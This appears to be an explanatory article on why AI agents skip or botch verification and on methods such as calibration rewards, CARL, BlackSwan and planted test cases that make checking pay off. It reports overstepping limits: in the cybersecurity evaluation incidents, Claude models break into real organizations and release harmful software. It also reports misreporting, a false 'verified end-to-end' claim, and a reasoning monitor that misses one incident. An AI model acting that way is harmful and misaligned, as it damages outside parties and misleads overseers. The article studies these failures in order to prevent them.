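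Hägele and colleagues' easy questions were ordinary exam questions, not altered versions of familiar ones, but Vo and colleagues' results suggest that altered questions produce systematic errors too. When they ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times on the altered images, each model gave its most common answer to a question 93% of the time on average. The models were right at least once in five tries on only 27% of questions. Asking the same model again, or another copy of it, is therefore a weak check on this kind of error.

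### Real systems that models treated as a simulation

The tests so far involve small details in short questions, but Anthropic has also found cases in which its models misjudged their whole situation and harmed outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. A fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident, which Anthropic had not yet studied in the same depth.

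The models' initial belief was reasonable given the false instruction. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing target wasn't strong evidence of a real system. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise, and Anthropic thinks a clear limit would probably have prevented the incidents. But the exercises ran for many hours, and signs that something was wrong accumulated.

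The three models that Anthropic studied closely responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. It had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable if the internet connection were real, but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that they were a replica of the internet. It later realized its mistake and stopped on its own.

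In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The September assessment revised this and identified two problems in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when that could cause harm.

To study the bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the original model had clearly done so for only about 1% of its actions during the incident. Part of this gap may arise because Anthropic asked the copies directly, whereas the original had to raise the question itself. But the original often mentioned the question, and in 72% of cases it described the evidence as part of the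 simulation.

Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, but such a test alone might not have stopped it. Anthropic replayed part of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one decisive point, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs. It abandoned its original route every time only when told directly that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

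The research model's case also shows the limits of checking, because the model made the check that Mythos 5 skipped but misread the results. Even its decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most of Anthropic's replays. Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of a skipped check. It almost never questioned whether it had permission to attack a company it recognized as real. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no permission.

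A model's own earlier steps seem to have made the problem worse. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. Something similar happened with the invented grids, where a pattern in the material outweighed the evidence about one cell.

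Greater capability doesn't explain the differences between these models. The research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 but at least tested its situation. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no single cause in training, but biased reasoning became less common when it added training aimed at good behaviour. It also warns that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the test was a simulation.

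Anthropic then tested whether automatic monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. The monitors would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated. The monitor was a separate system but made the same mistake, much as copies of a model can give the same wrong answer.

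## What makes capable models check again?

Under the earlier rule, a check is worth running when d(1 − p)L exceeds c. Developers can make checks easier to run (lower c), give the model a better estimate of p, change what training rewards, or raise d by basing checks on different information. A monitor that only reads the model's reasoning adds a check but little new information. Developers can also require the check, so that the model no longer decides whether to run it.

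### Cheaper checks

After changing a program, a coding agent can run the project's existing tests, but many of them may be unrelated to the change. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) presents TestPrune, which selects a small set of relevant tests. With these tests, the resolution rate of two agents on reported software problems rose by 8.0% to 9.4%, and the agents took fewer steps and cost less to run. The gain may come from a higher d as well as a lower c, because the selected tests were more relevant.

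Lowering c changes a model's behaviour only if the model takes c into account. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 questions about obscure facts and let it search once before each answer. A right answer earned 1 point without a search but only 0.1 to 0.65 points after one, and the prompt stated the exact figure. The model adapted only weakly to that figure. It often answered without searching if something plausible came to mind and searched otherwise, the habit that makes a familiar-looking `-n` dangerous. With written reasoning switched off, it searched on 98% of questions, however much a search reduced the reward.

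### A better estimate of the chance of error

In that experiment, the model had the value of c but only a poor estimate of p. Ding and colleagues had it rate its confidence on each question, then adjusted that figure using its record on other questions. This cut the calibration error from 0.62 to 0.03. With the adjusted figure in the prompt, the model searched about as often as before (65% of questions instead of 61%), but more often when the penalty for searching was low and less often when it was high. Its average reward rose only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293.

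The effect was much larger in a game with three boxes, one of which held a prize. The model could guess immediately or open boxes to check, but each check shrank the prize. Qwen3-8B played the best strategy in 23% of games, and in 94% when the prompt gave the probability for each box. That comparison is a little unfair, since nobody could know the best move without the probabilities. With the probabilities but no written reasoning, the model played the best strategy in only 20% of games, so it needed written reasoning as well as the probabilities.

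Ding and colleagues also trained the model to read data files whose format it could partly guess from the file name. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code without testing, and both reduced the reward. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it always tested something before running any code, even when a failed run reduced the reward only slightly. So the penalty on each check did not stop the model from checking too much, contrary to the simple argument about training. When the prompt included estimated probabilities for each format, the trained model sometimes ran its code first, and its average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

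Another approach is to train the model to state its own confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with the reward

a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it claims to be certain, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, which averages 0.2. If it says 60%, it earns 0.84 or −0.36, which averages 0.36. Damani and colleagues prove that honest confidence always earns the most on average, and that the model still does best by giving its likeliest answer.

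If a model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is p². This would make checking more valuable, although the paper doesn't discuss it. In the earlier training example, checking would stay worthwhile up to about 97.2% accuracy instead of 94.4%.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two passages, and removed one or both passages from many of them. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, the model's calibration error was 0.37. With a new reward it was 0.03, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, against 63.0% with the plain reward). On six other sets of questions, training with the plain reward raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the new reward lowered it to 0.21.

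An average error of 21 percentage points is still far too large for a decision like the one about `tidyup`, where the help page stops being worth reading at 97.8%. The models in these experiments also had no tools, so the results don't show that a model would look something up when it states low confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this kind of reward by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

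### Credit for searches that helped

*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) describes CARL, which trains a model to decide whether to search. Ordinary search training scores a whole attempt by its final answer, so it tends to reward pointless searches when the attempt succeeds and penalize useful ones when it fails.

CARL splits each attempt into segments. The model writes a search or a calculation, condenses the result into a short note, and can repeat this any number of times before it answers. At every boundary between segments, a critic estimates the chance that the attempt will end in a right answer. A segment's credit is the change in this estimate from its start to its end. For the last segment, the actual result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) replaces the final estimate.

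Suppose the critic first estimates a 30% chance of a correct answer. A search finds the right page, and the estimate rises to 70%. The model then records a date incorrectly in its note, the estimate falls to 45%, and the final answer is wrong. The search gains 0.40, the note loses 0.25, and the wrong answer loses the remaining 0.45, so the useful search earns credit even though the attempt failed. On a question the model already knows, the estimate might start at 95% and stay there after a search, so the search earns nothing. CARL therefore stops rewarding searches that make no difference, without adding a penalty for searching.

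All of this depends on how accurately the critic predicts the model's limits. Kumar and colleagues first trained the critic on the model's own attempts, some with tools and some without, using only whether each final answer was right. For a model with seven billion weights, when the trained critic was given one question the model could answer from memory and one it couldn't, it ranked them correctly 93% of the time.

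The table compares that model with one that had standard search training. A question counts as answerable from memory if the original model got it right at least once in five attempts without tools.

| | Standard search training | CARL |
|---|---|---|
| Used a tool on questions answerable from memory | 82.6% | 38.6% |
| Used a tool on other questions | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| Right on questions answerable from memory | 77.2% | 87.0% |
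| Confident wrong answers on 200 other questions | 24% | 9% |

CARL mostly removed needless tool calls, because the standard model already searched on nearly every question it couldn't answer. Some of these calls may have been useful, though, because a model that is right once in five attempts needs a tool by the stricter standard of Cheng and colleagues.

Without tools, the original model gave confident wrong answers to 62% of the 200 questions, so 9% is a large improvement. But the overall scores of CARL's model imply that it matched the expected answer on only about 28% of questions like these, compared with about 22% for the standard model, so most of its failures must have been something other than confident wrong answers, such as hedged answers or none at all. Kumar and colleagues attribute the drop from 24% to 9% to CARL's way of assigning credit, but they acknowledge elsewhere that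 comparing the two methods doesn't isolate its effect. For example, CARL also replaces raw search results with the model's notes.

A needless search can make a model less accurate. The researchers forced CARL's model to use a tool on 200 questions it could answer from memory. When the tool returned a passage about something else, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 79.5%.

### Looking for evidence against an action

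A model can be willing to check and still look in the wrong place, as Claude did when it searched for one kind of error after a release. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. If the agent confirms the total and the guest list on the invitation but misses a message in which one guest cancelled, its plan can pass every check meant to confirm it and still be wrong.

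The BlackSwan method applies whenever an agent is about to change something. The model first predicts what the action will achieve and lists specific ways the prediction could be wrong. It then looks for evidence, using only read-only actions, and must mark each suspicion as true, false or impossible to settle in advance. If any suspicion is true, the model withholds the action and drafts another.

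Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in nine simulated apps. Qwen3.5-27B completed 84.7% of the harder tasks with BlackSwan and 58.4% without verification. ACCORD, a method that looks for evidence supporting each action, reached 63.5% in their reconstruction and 69.8% in its original paper.

Those methods differ in several ways, so Oh and colleagues also varied two features of BlackSwan separately, with written reasoning switched off. The table shows the share of harder tasks completed.

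| | Wrote the list before looking | Decided what to look for along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Sought evidence against the action | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Sought evidence for the action | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for evidence against an action helped only when the model had specified in advance what it would look for. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model that raises concerns as it goes tends to pick ones that look easy to settle. The chess players whose eyes kept returning to the solution they already had may have had a similar problem.

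The two methods also handle doubt differently. ACCORD approves an action by default, and it rejected 8.4% of those it examined, while BlackSwan rejected 54.4%. BlackSwan's rejections of final actions were fairly well targeted, occurring in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. ACCORD rejected the final action in 1.8% of failed tasks and 4.1% of successful ones. In more than half of ACCORD's failures, none of its checks had covered the app where the mistake was.

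On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. On GLM-5.3-Flash, the strongest model without verification, completion rose only from 77.5% to 83.5%. But this cut its failures by about 27%, proportionally more than for the weakest model, so the smaller gain doesn't show that strong models benefit less. When an instruction is ambiguous, the method may also flag the same uncertainty repeatedly without being able to resolve it.

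### A check or a second attempt?

A model that verifies its answer usually also gets another attempt at the task, which alone might fix the mistake. Tao and Yin (2026) separated the effect of verifying from that of another attempt in *When Tools Silently Lie*. Their agents answered questions about small tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. A program between the agent and its tool altered a result, for example by attaching the highest figure to the wrong store. It gave no warning and left the table intact, so the agent could always find the right answer by reading the rows. Three GPT-based agents succeeded on 92% to 99% of 118 tasks with unaltered results and on 59% to 67% with altered ones.

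Tao and Yin then compared four procedures using Claude Haiku 4.5. The three with a second attempt had the same limits on steps and tokens, and the agent's final answer always came from the second attempt.

| Procedure | What the second attempt received | Right despite an altered result | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | No second attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Plain second attempt | The question only | 100% | 36 seconds |
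| Verification | The question, the first answer and an instruction to check it | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Verification with a list of common errors | The same, plus the list | 97% | 40 seconds |

The plain second attempt did at least as well as either form of verification. Without that control, the rise from 89% to 97% would have looked like a benefit of careful checking. The program altered only one result per task, so any second look at the data could reveal the correct result. The first answer may also have influenced the attempts that received it.

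However, automatic scoring made verification look worse than it was. When people graded 20 of the tasks, the score for plain verification rose from 80% to 100%, matching the second attempt. It is safer to conclude that the instruction to verify had no detectable benefit than that it did harm.

In a further experiment, Tao and Yin controlled the data an agent would find when it checked again. They used 24 tasks on public data and ran each twice. With unaltered data, fresh attempts were right 48 times out of 48, and reviews of the earlier work 47 times. When the program altered every relevant value, both were right 0 times out of 48. Accuracy depended far more on the data the check returned than on whether the agent retried or reviewed.

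They also ran 1,572 attempts in which the program could alter any result, including those of checks. In 101 of them, the agent gave the altered answer after checking, and in 78 of those, every relevant check had returned altered data. A check that uses the same faulty tool has a d close to zero, however diligent it looks in a log. The tables had at most 12 rows, so the experiments provide little evidence about long investigations, where finding the right rows is part of the difficulty.

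### Required tests

A developer can tell a model to test its work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on 500 real software issues. Without being told to write tests, the models varied widely in how often they did. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the issues and wrote a new test file for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote one for 97.6%. Claude Opus 4.5, which solved the most issues, wrote tests for 83.6%.

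Chen and colleagues then told two models to write at least one test file, and told two others to write none.

| Model | Instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

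None of the changes in the number of issues solved was statistically significant. The losses for Kimi and DeepSeek could still be real, since the uncertainty range for Kimi runs from 6.4 percentage points worse to 1.2 better. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same, but it solved 27 issues it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved.

Agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's own tests or try out a line of code, so these results don't show that testing is useless. But many of the test files that agents did write checked very little. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests, it included only about 5 statements per issue that would fail if something was wrong. About 20 others printed a value, which the model would have to read and recognize as wrong to catch a mistake.

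More than half of the statements that could fail compared a result with an exact value. If the model has misunderstood the issue, the expected value may reflect the same misunderstanding as the code, and the test will pass. Tests that people wrote earlier don't have this weakness, which may partly explain why TestPrune's selection helped when an instruction to write new tests didn't.

### Evidence for each claim

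A developer can require evidence for what the agent reports instead of requiring a particular test. An agent that says "verified" would have to include the command it ran and the output. A program could compare both with the log, as *AgentSWE* does. This would have exposed Claude's false claim that the revenue workflow was "verified end-to-end", since Claude never ran it. It wouldn't have helped with the release that Claude called healthy, because Claude had searched the logs.

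The closest measured effect comes from BlackSwan, which requires a verdict on every listed suspicion, based on observations. Writing the list in advance raised completion by 8.9 percentage points when the model looked for evidence against the action, and by 3.4 points when it looked for support. A rule about evidence may therefore work better if it also specifies, before the agent starts looking, which claims need evidence.

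### Checklists and planted errors

Hospitals have tried required checks on a large scale. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has a team confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that deaths after surgery in Scotland fell by a relative 36.6% with the checklist, with no similar trend among patients who didn't have surgery. But the checklist was part of a wider national safety programme, which may explain some of the fall. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports that deaths in Ontario fell by only 8.5%, which wasn't statistically significant.

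A surgical safety checklist did not consistently reduce complications across the 25 studies reviewed in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*. In one of them, an American study, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the overall infection rate hardly changed. A checklist can also become a formality, as it did for the pilots who answered items without looking. An agent that has to tick "tests run" could tick it without running them unless something verifies the tick.

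Airport security uses another method, testing screeners with fake threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners then see threats more often than passengers carry them, and they find out whether they missed one. Airports also use the results to measure each screener's performance.

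*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested whether planted items help people find real ones. Students looked for rare letters among similar shapes, and in some blocks the researchers added displays that contained a target and gave feedback afterwards. In an experiment with two kinds of target, this raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68% to 76%. Eye tracking showed that the students looked earlier at items resembling the target planted most often, but didn't look at more items before giving up. In another experiment, where every planted target was of one kind, detection of the other kind didn't improve.

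Developers could plant misleading cases in training in the same way. In the earlier example, one shifted case in a thousand training tasks was too few to make checking worthwhile, but with the same figures about 9% would be enough, provided the model can't distinguish shifted cases from the rest. If it can, it may, like the students, learn to check only the kinds of case the developer planted. A model trained on misleading command options might read every help page and still rely on an outdated label in a spreadsheet.

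Planted cases could also measure how often a working agent skips checks, as they do for airport screeners. Recent models are good at telling artificial sessions from real ones, so planting a single misleading option in a real session would probably give a more accurate figure than using a fully artificial one. As in an airport, the planted item would have to be harmless if the agent missed it.
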